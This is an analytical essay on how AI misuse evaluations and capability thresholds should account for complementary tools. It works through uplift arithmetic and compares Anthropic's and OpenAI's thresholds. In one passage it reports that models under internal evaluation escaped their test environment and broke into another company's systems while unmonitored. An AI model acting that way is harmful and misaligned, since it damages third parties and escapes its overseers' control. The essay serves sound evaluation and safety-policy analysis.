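# How AI misuse evaluations should account for cheap complementary tools

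## What do dangerous capability thresholds measure, and what do they leave out?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, mainly through cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Companies try to decide in advance how they will act on the results. They set a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and commit to adding stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Regulators can also set thresholds.

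The arrangement dates from 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls it an if-then commitment. If a model has a given capability, given protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. When Karnofsky wrote, three developers had published detailed frameworks of this kind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework as of October 2025. Governments have since moved in the same direction. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point to the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which developers promised to state which risks they would treat as intolerable, and to newer laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53. The California law concerns risks of contributing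 materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

### From a test result to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes how the industry body's member companies usually set capability thresholds and test for them. A developer works with specialists to describe how a severe harm might happen and who might attempt it. From those scenarios, it identifies the abilities that would make the harm much easier, sets them as thresholds, and tests each new model for them. Some frameworks list the safeguards that must follow a positive result. Others require a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before the developer decides on release.

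It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards, citing preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That November, Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Errors in measuring capabilities can lead developers to release a dangerous model with too little protection or hold back a useful one.

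### Ability as a stand-in for harm

AI developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, using ability as a proxy for risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that this proxy often neglects the circumstances on which the real risk depends, such as who the attackers are. Older safety-critical industries state their limits as probabilities of disaster, and the paper gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers have no comparable accident record to work from.

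A simple formula shows how much the proxy leaves open. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. What AI adds is this quantity with AI minus the same quantity without it. A capability evaluation bears most directly on P, and only for the kind of user and working conditions that the evaluators had in mind. It gives much less information about N.

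N matters because of reach, meaning how many actors can complete a task and at what scale. If ten trained pastry cooks each try a difficult cake once and succeed half the time, they will produce about five good cakes. A thousand beginners who succeed one time in twenty will produce about fifty. A recipe that brings in the beginners therefore adds more good cakes than one that makes the professionals perfect, but a test of the best cook's skill would not detect that increase.

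The chance of success also depends on much more than the model. The draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the model as "only one element of misuse risk". Causing public harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The rest may require physical infrastructure or a means of distribution, and existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the outcome more than any software does.

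### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the easiest evaluations to run. Evaluators put standard questions to a model, often on biology or computer security, and compare its score with that of an earlier model they have already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse, they may test no further. A model that cannot answer questions about a subject is unlikely to guide anyone through the work, but one that answers them all may still be a poor guide. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that easy tests are reassuring while models fail them, but that a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

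Automated agent tasks come closer to real work. Evaluators give the model a goal inside a computer environment, let it act over many steps, and record how far it gets. Anterola and colleagues use one such test as evidence, a 32-step task in a simulated company network. They regard it as the best public proxy for sustained cyber ability, but caution that it does not directly estimate success against real organisations.

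Results on agent tasks depend heavily on the scaffold and elicitation that evaluators supply. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. For a car repair, it might let the model search a parts catalogue, keep notes on what the owner has already checked, and try another diagnosis when the first one fails. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance from a model. A car owner who provides photographs and the service history, and asks the model to rule out causes one at a time, elicits more from it than one who only types "my car won't start". NIST advises evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and the effort a determined attacker could make.

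A bottleneck is the step that limits the whole task however much the other steps improve. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators ask specialists which step now stops most people from causing a given harm, then test whether the model removes that obstacle. They often use expert performance as the benchmark. If novices with the model still fall well short of experts at that step, the Frontier Model Forum treats that as evidence that the obstacle remains. The result depends on which step evaluators choose, so a model that fails at one step may still help with another that nobody tested.

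In controlled trials, researchers give some participants a model, withhold it from others, and compare how well both groups do on a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. The difference is called uplift, which is how much more a given person or group can achieve with the model than at a stated baseline without it. The baseline is whatever resources the comparison group has. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that trials should have at least three arms: people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. People working alone should keep their search engines and ordinary software, since taking these away would overstate the model's uplift.

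Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 20 in 100 travellers can translate a restaurant menu with a phrasebook, and 75 in 100 can do it with a model, U is 3.75. If the comparison group also gets a dictionary app, so that 50 succeed without the model, U drops to 1.5, even though the model and the travellers are the same. If the model working alone translates 60 menus in 100, a second ratio, 75 divided by 60, shows that people and the model together do 1.25 times as well as the model alone, which is the better of the two. If nobody succeeds without the model, U has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat this as a warning that the model has made a new actor capable.

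Trials are the most direct of the four methods, but they are slow and expensive. They are also biased, because the organisers give participants a well-defined goal, a workplace and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. For the top of the scale, Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and base key decisions on. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as the dangerous one. Such a test would be costly, and Karnofsky intends it partly as a target to design cheaper tests around. A model could pass even a limit eval and still add little danger outside the test. Karnofsky thinks the developer of a model that passes should still act as though the danger were real, because no practical way of ruling it out remains.

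### More than what?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps particular people with a particular task. Marginal risk applies the same idea to society: it is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, and stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Uplift ratios need the same caution, since a fivefold gain may raise success from one attempt in 10,000 to five in 10,000, or from one in ten to five in ten.

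The result then depends on whether a developer compares its new model with a world without AI, its own previous model, or the models its competitors have already released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that if each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, every release can look safe while the total risk grows. A baseline that includes other AI models also already includes some of the complementary tools being evaluated, since a user could combine those models with the new one.

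### Tools outside the model

Outside tools can make a model more or less useful. A complementary tool is anything outside the model that makes its help more useful, whether software, equipment, another model or a skilled helper. For example, an electronic reader that displays a car's fault codes is complementary because a model can explain codes the owner doesn't understand. A substitute does the same job as the model, so having one makes the model less useful. A car owner whose neighbour is a good mechanic gains little from the model's diagnosis. Composition is the joining of several tools or models to complete a task that none can complete alone. To find an unfamiliar address, a driver needs a satellite receiver to supply a position, a digital map to supply the roads, and a routing program to choose among them.

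The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that bottleneck assessments typically examine one model in isolation and can miss cases where one model's strengths cover another's weaknesses. It adds that a model may fail such an assessment with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. A result can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

### Ladders and gates

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, offers an image that helps keep the user in mind. A gate marks the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the outcome. A ladder represents the resources and expertise the actor uses to climb: training, money, materials, staff, access and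 tools. Nearly everyone arrives with part of the ladder already built. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but others stay missing.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The least skilled user learns the most from a model, but their chances of building a weapon may change the least. A novice may get a clear explanation of the physics and be no closer to a weapon, because they have no material, facilities or organisation. A trained expert has more of what is needed but still lacks those three things. A state with scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme has most of what it needs, and a model may supply some of the knowledge it still lacks. Musheno cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower knowledge barriers for states in this position.

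Cyber operations differ because they take place almost entirely on computers, where a model can carry out many of the steps itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal security evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Musheno describes the models as having completed many of the steps autonomously. A threshold that doesn't specify the user cannot cover both situations well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds this omission common in the industry's wording and warns that tests which neglect expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

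The ladder image is flawed because each rung adds about the same height, whereas how much a tool helps depends on what the user already has. The fault-code reader is useless to an owner with no spanner, but it lets an owner who lacks only the diagnosis complete the repair.

### Which way the error runs

A stand-alone evaluation tests a model without the outside tools, helpers or equipment that a real user could add. There are good reasons to suspect that such tests systematically understate what the model adds. Evaluators have limited time, attackers can combine models, and better scaffolds keep appearing after the test is over. But a stand-alone score can also overstate the danger, because the user may already have a substitute for the model or face a physical bottleneck that advice can't remove. NIST notes that cheap early tests can suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and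 realistic tests don't confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) concludes that tests that omit tools, users and combinations of components can overstate practical performance or leave relevant behaviour unexamined.

NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect the model to pose in the world, partly because people learn to augment a model after its release. A standard margin would correct stand-alone tests if they always underestimated risk by a similar amount. But if they underestimate or overestimate risk depending on the task and the user, a single margin will be too small for some models and needlessly strict for others, and evaluators will have to find out which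 additions matter in each case.

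## When does a cheap addition multiply a capability, and when does it add nothing?

Economists have a test for whether two things are worth more together than apart, and it applies almost unchanged to a model and a tool. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the others, a definition that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. It is broader than the one in ordinary price theory, where two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one leads people to use less of the other. Because Edgeworth's definition doesn't depend on prices, it also covers things that nobody buys by the unit, such as a firm's policies or a person's skill.

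Milgrom and Roberts wanted to explain why foreign companies that copied a single Japanese business practice were often disappointed. They argued that each practice made the others more effective, so a company that imported one without the rest lost much of the benefit and could even end up worse off. Assessing each practice separately would therefore have given the wrong estimate of its value.

To apply the definition here, let p(m,t) be a person's chance of completing a task, where m is 1 if they have the model and 0 if they don't, and t is 1 or 0 in the same way for the tool. Then:

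Stand-alone uplift = p(1,0) − p(0,0)

Uplift given the tool = p(1,1) − p(0,1)

Interaction = uplift given the tool − stand-alone uplift

The model and the tool are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If the interaction is zero, a stand-alone evaluation gives the right uplift whether or not the user has the tool. The model changes the tool's value by the same amount as the tool changes the model's.

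### Why the steps of a task multiply

A positive interaction can arise whenever a task fails if any one of its steps fails. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this pattern after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. In Kremer's model each worker performs one step and has a skill q, which can be read as the chance of doing that step without a ruinous mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole product comes out right is

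q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output. Ten workers with a skill of 0.95 get the product right about 60 per cent of the time, and ten with a skill of 0.99 about 90 per cent. Because the skills are multiplied together, raising q₁ also improves output more when the other workers are more skilled. Kremer used this to explain why firms with skilled staff pay the most for one more skilled employee.

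### A two-step task in numbers

Suppose a car owner has one try at diagnosing a fault and then fitting a new part. Unaided, the owner has a 0.2 chance of getting each step right. A model raises the chance of a correct diagnosis to 0.8, and a cheap set of spanners raises the chance of fitting the part correctly to 0.8. Neither helps with the other step. These numbers are illustrative.

The chance of a finished repair is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, with neither aid. It rises to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, with either the model or the spanners alone, and to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, with both. The model's stand-alone uplift is therefore 0.12, and its uplift given the spanners is 0.48. The interaction is the difference between these two uplifts, 0.36.

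An evaluator who compared owners with both aids to owners with neither would get 0.60, the combined effect of the model and the spanners. That is too much to credit to the model, because the spanners alone would have raised the chance of success from 0.04 to 0.16. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves 0.48. Medical researchers face the same problem when two exposures affect one disease. The reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* treats the main aim as understanding how the joint effect differs from the effect of each exposure without the other.

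The choice between differences and ratios also matters. In the car example, the model quadruples the chance of success, from 0.04 to 0.16 without spanners and from 0.16 to 0.64 with them. The ratio U that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would be 4 in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at ratios would conclude that the spanners made no difference to the model's value. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, warn that when two treatments are tested together, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. As with marginal risk, the absolute difference is usually more useful. Per hundred owners, the model adds 12 finished repairs without spanners and 48 with them.

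### When another step stays weak

Now suppose the manufacturer has stopped making the part, and the owner has only a 0.05 chance of finding one, with or without the model and the spanners. Every probability of success falls to a twentieth, so the uplift given the spanners drops from 0.48 to 0.024. The model and the spanners are still complements, but even a perfect model and perfect spanners could not raise the chance of success above 0.05.

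Economists call such steps weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) defines them by an elasticity of substitution below one, meaning that plenty of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives computing as an example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

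So the number of steps a model can help with is a poor guide to its effect. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues the same about jobs, where the share of steps that AI can perform may mislead when the steps depend on one another. In the three-step repair, the model and the spanners make two of the steps four times as likely to succeed, but the owner still fails about 97 times in 100.

A weak link protects only against someone who has to complete the whole chain. Jones points out that weak links may also speed up the risks from AI, because damaging a single link in a chain that other people depend on can do great harm. Someone who wants to do that needs to succeed only once, however difficult the other steps are.

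### When the tool does the model's job

The result changes if we replace the spanners with an electronic reader that identifies the faulty part. Like the model, the reader raises the chance of a correct diagnosis to 0.8 but doesn't help with the fitting. Without the reader, the model still raises an owner's chance of success by 0.12. With the reader, that chance is already 0.16, and adding the model doesn't change it. The model's uplift given the reader is therefore zero, and the interaction is −0.12.

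| Case | Neither | Model only | Tool only | Both | Stand-alone uplift | Uplift given the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanners (help a different step) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Spanners, with a scarce part | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Reader (helps the same step) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |

The stand-alone uplift is 0.12 whether the shops sell the spanners or the reader. Even a careful stand-alone test therefore cannot show whether the model will be four times as useful to a user with the tool or no use at all. Evaluators need to know how the parts of the task combine. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that a test score means little without a theory of what the task requires. They distinguish an "AND gate", where success takes all of several skills, from an "OR gate", where any one of them is enough.

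Few real tools are perfect substitutes. The zero in the table depends on the model and the reader misdiagnosing the same cars. If their errors are independent, and the owner can recognise the right answer when either gives it, the chance of a correct diagnosis rises to 0.96. The model then adds about 0.03 for someone who already has the reader.

### What a low price changes

These formulas don't include price, so a free tool can add nothing to a model's value and an expensive one can quadruple it. A low price matters because it increases the number of people who have the tool.

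*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws the same distinction for the cost of training AI models. As training becomes cheaper, more actors can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor can get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to the same standard of accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so far more people could afford to train one.

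If a share s of car owners have spanners, the model's average uplift is

(1 − s) × 0.12 + s × 0.48

Suppose 1,000 owners each try one repair. If spanners are expensive and 5 per cent of owners have them, the model adds about 138 finished repairs. If the price falls and 90 per cent have them, it adds about 444. Wider ownership of readers has the opposite effect. The model adds 114 repairs when 5 per cent of owners have a reader and only 12 when 90 per cent do, so a cheap substitute can remove almost all of a model's contribution.

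These calculations assume that the tool's owners are otherwise typical, but they often aren't. Early buyers of an expensive tool may be experts who have less to gain from the model's advice. The calculations also hold the number of attempts fixed, although cheap, effective tools might persuade more people to try. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of actors, the attempts each one makes and the chance of success separately, so they can account for a tool's effect on each. They acknowledge that they do not model how the chance of success affects the number of actors, although more people could be expected to try as their chances improve.

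### Crossing a threshold without a new model

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once its users have at least a 0.5 chance of finishing the repair. It tests the model before spanners are on sale, finds a chance of 0.16, and releases it. The following year a shop starts selling spanners, and the chance rises to 0.64, which is above the threshold. The model hasn't changed, and repeating the original test would still give 0.16.

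The spanners need not be very good for this to happen. A user with the model diagnoses the fault correctly 80 per cent of the time, so they reach the threshold once their chance of fitting the part is 62.5 per cent.

A limit on uplift and a limit on overall success can give different results. If the developer had set its limit at an uplift of 0.1, the model would exceed it when tested alone but fall below it once every owner had a reader, even though owners with the model would be exactly as successful as before. A limit set at a 0.15 chance of success would call for safeguards even on a model that contributed nothing, because owners with spanners and no model already exceed it.

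### If the steps are not independent

People who succeed at one step are usually more likely to succeed at the next, but the multiplication above assumes the two are independent. Suppose 20 owners in every 100 are handy. They always diagnose the fault unaided, and they fit the part half the time. The other 80 never diagnose the fault unaided, and they fit the part one time in eight. The average chance of success is still 0.2 for each step, but 10 owners in 100 finish the repair without help, instead of 4.

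With the model, 60 more owners reach a correct diagnosis, but most of them then fail to fit the part, so the stand-alone uplift is only 0.075. If spanners raise everyone's chance of fitting the part to 0.8, the uplift given the spanners is 0.48, as before. Shared skill has therefore widened the gap between the two uplifts. If the 80 less handy owners had no chance of fitting a part without spanners, a stand-alone trial would show no uplift.

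Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. These chances can be multiplied even when the steps are related. But the AI model changes who reaches the later steps, so an estimate based on people who got there unaided will be too high for those who got there with its help.

The same question arises when an AI agent performs the whole chain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses independent steps as a baseline, under which an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate as tasks get longer, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task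 hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual evidence, a curve of success against task length, cannot show which view is right, because mixing hard and easy tasks can produce an apparent decline even if the risk within each task is constant. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful null model, but describes real runs as tending either to go well or to derail completely.

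One reason for the split is that mistakes lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that this happened in 20 to 48 per cent of failures on each of three agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the final failure, and the agents usually ignored it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents recover. Where early errors do spread, though, a tool that catches them also improves every later step, so its interaction with the model will be larger than the simple product suggests.

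### If people can try again

Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. Someone who can repeat the whole task escapes that limit. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each car owner gets ten attempts, the chance of success is now 0.34 with neither aid, 0.83 with the model or the spanners alone, and almost 1 with both. The model's stand-alone uplift has risen to 0.49, while its uplift given the spanners has fallen to 0.17. The interaction is negative, even though the model and the spanners still help with different steps, because repeated attempts can substitute for either aid. The stand-alone test therefore overstates what the model adds for someone who owns the spanners.

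The gain from repeated attempts depends on each one being a fresh chance, and for AI agents it often isn't. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83 per cent of cases, all of a model's runs at a given task had the same result, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. In the extreme case, where a given owner can either always or never repair a given car, ten attempts are no better than one and the original figures still apply. The money or materials used up by each attempt can also limit how many a person can make.

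Retrying a single step has a different effect from starting over. Kremer describes a version of the O-ring model in which workers notice a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on the product, as when Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if an assistant's work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. If the car owner can spot a failed step and gets three tries at each, the stand-alone uplift is about 0.25 and the uplift given the spanners is about 0.50, so the two are still complements. Software can make this kind of checking cheap. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task into the smallest possible steps so that an agent can focus on one at a time and make fewer errors. A scaffold that does this can complete a long chain of steps that would seem bound to fail if one simply multiplied the single-try success rates.

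### If the list of steps is wrong

Evaluators can also misjudge what the task involves. If they overlook a necessary step that succeeds half the time, every probability in the example is twice as high as it should be, and so is the uplift. If they overlook another route to the goal, their estimate will be too low. For example, if a local workshop can copy the discontinued part, the chance of obtaining one is 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the model's uplift for an owner with spanners rises from 0.024 to 0.24. The workshop's service may be cheap and technically unremarkable, but it raises the uplift more than any further improvement to the model would.

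A model can also help with steps that the evaluators did not assign to it. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. If an owner who no longer has to work out the diagnosis takes more care with the fitting, and this raises the fitting's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3, the stand-alone uplift rises from 0.12 to 0.20 even without any tool.

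Breaking a task into finer steps does not necessarily solve the problem. Murray and colleagues note that detailed models reveal bottlenecks but inevitably miss some routes that an expert might have allowed for in an overall judgement. They acknowledge that they simplified their own calculations by leaving out unlisted routes, and they favour scenarios that have been common in the past. They defend that choice for forecasts of about a year, arguing that new combinations probably account for only a small part of the risk in that time.

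## What do current thresholds assume about a user's tools?

Developers can account for a user's tools in the wording of a threshold as well as in the test. To do so, they need to state who the user is, what tools and money that user has, and what baseline they are comparing against. They also need to decide whether to treat a test result as a best estimate of the model's ability or only as a minimum. Two of the largest developers answer these questions differently, and leave them open for some thresholds.

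### Novices and well-funded teams

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the novice threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The team threshold concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

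According to footnotes to the team threshold, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading international programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world in which, for example, the team had only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore treats the team's money and staff as complements to the model, and the model as a substitute for the missing specialist. Anthropic calls scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier", so the threshold is in effect a test of whether the model removes that barrier. If something else became the main barrier, a model could meet the definition while adding less danger than Anthropic had in mind.

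The novice threshold has no such footnotes and specifies no budget, equipment, helpers or baseline. Under the policy, one evaluator could give test participants only a chat window, while another could give them a full set of commercial software. Yet cheap tools matter most for novices. A team with millions of dollars can already afford almost any cheap tool, so a fall in price hardly changes what it can do, but a novice's chances may depend on it.

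OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assumes a similar novice, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Of its two levels, High requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to tools and equipment. That last criterion covers the model and its tools together, so evaluators don't need to describe a user.

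OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't specify a user either. A model meets it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, describes this level as substantial uplift to "small organizations". The Critical threshold covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company delayed a release in November to improve its protections against hacking.

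| Threshold | Assumed user | User's tools and money | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: new weapons | A well-resourced team | Millions of dollars, recent PhD graduates | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | A novice | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
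| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or none | Tools and equipment if the model works alone | Not stated |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Not stated in 2025, small organisations in 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | None, or someone who supplies a goal | Unspecified tools for the model | Not stated |

OpenAI also uses the 2021 date to decide which dangers to track. It tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. This condition accounts for scale and cost, which most of the thresholds themselves leave out.

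OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for nuclear weapons. The company cites the physical barriers and argues that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It keeps the subject under research instead. The thresholds therefore don't cover a model's effect on a state or group that already has the material and equipment.

### "The right tools and access"

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that it had, and that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI repeated that description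 in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) when it released the model two days later.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less output. In the expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

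The finding describes a combination of a model, tools and access, but OpenAI does not define the tools or the access. "Access" could mean access to a less restricted version of the model or to the systems under attack, and these would be very different obstacles for an attacker. OpenAI's published benchmark results are for the version of Astra meant for approved users of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Ordinary users get a more restricted version.

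The company also did not publish results for the tools without Astra, or for Astra without the tools, so the interaction between them is unknown. The comparison with Sol comes closest to measuring what Astra adds. If both models had the same tools, the difference between their scores is the improvement from one OpenAI model to the next, which is a much narrower comparison than one against a 2021 baseline.

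OpenAI's restatements of the threshold in August and September also drop the term "tool-augmented". This may only be an abbreviation, but under the full wording, a model that needs ordinary outside software to succeed is still Critical. Without the term, a developer could argue that a model that fails unaided is below the threshold, even if every likely attacker has the software.

The safeguards are more explicit about tools. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. It had previously focused on work that combined an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems or networks, and had not monitored all training that used tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*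 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra by the existing thresholds. In August 2026 it promised to revise the framework to unite its safeguards across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models "and the environments in which they operate". It gave no date and did not say whether the thresholds would change. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for the safety arguments the company wants before frontier training continues, and said that a framework to codify them was still in progress.

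### Is a test result a minimum?

OpenAI tries to measure everything the attacker in its scenario could get out of a model. It tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the model's weights (the numerical parameters), which anyone could then retrain, it also tests what further training would add. Because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, it treats a one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It doesn't say how far real-world capability might exceed that result.

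Anthropic's policy once called for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 it replaced this with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how later progress would change the results. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

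Version 3.4 has no equivalent of OpenAI's lower-bound rule. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety. Developers could therefore consider a user's tools in detail or ignore them, and two developers could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model.

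OpenAI's reading makes sense for ability, but a minimum for ability is not a minimum for uplift. If evaluators find that a model diagnoses 80 per cent of car faults, a better scaffold might reveal that it can diagnose 90 per cent. Yet a cheap substitute, like the electronic reader in the car example, may remove the model's value to the user even as the scaffold raises its score.

Even for ability, a test gives a true minimum only if it measures the right thing. Astra might have seen the benchmark's answers in training, so its score could have overstated its ability. In its compliance framework, OpenAI also takes a view close to Karnofsky's, that passing easy tests does not show that a model has crossed a threshold.

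### Tools that arrive after the test

A new tool can push an already released model over a threshold, so it matters what prompts a developer to test the model again. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new and updated deployments, such as letting users retrain a model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. OpenAI makes all these changes itself. Another company's product would not by itself count as a new deployment, although OpenAI also commits to monitoring advances in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

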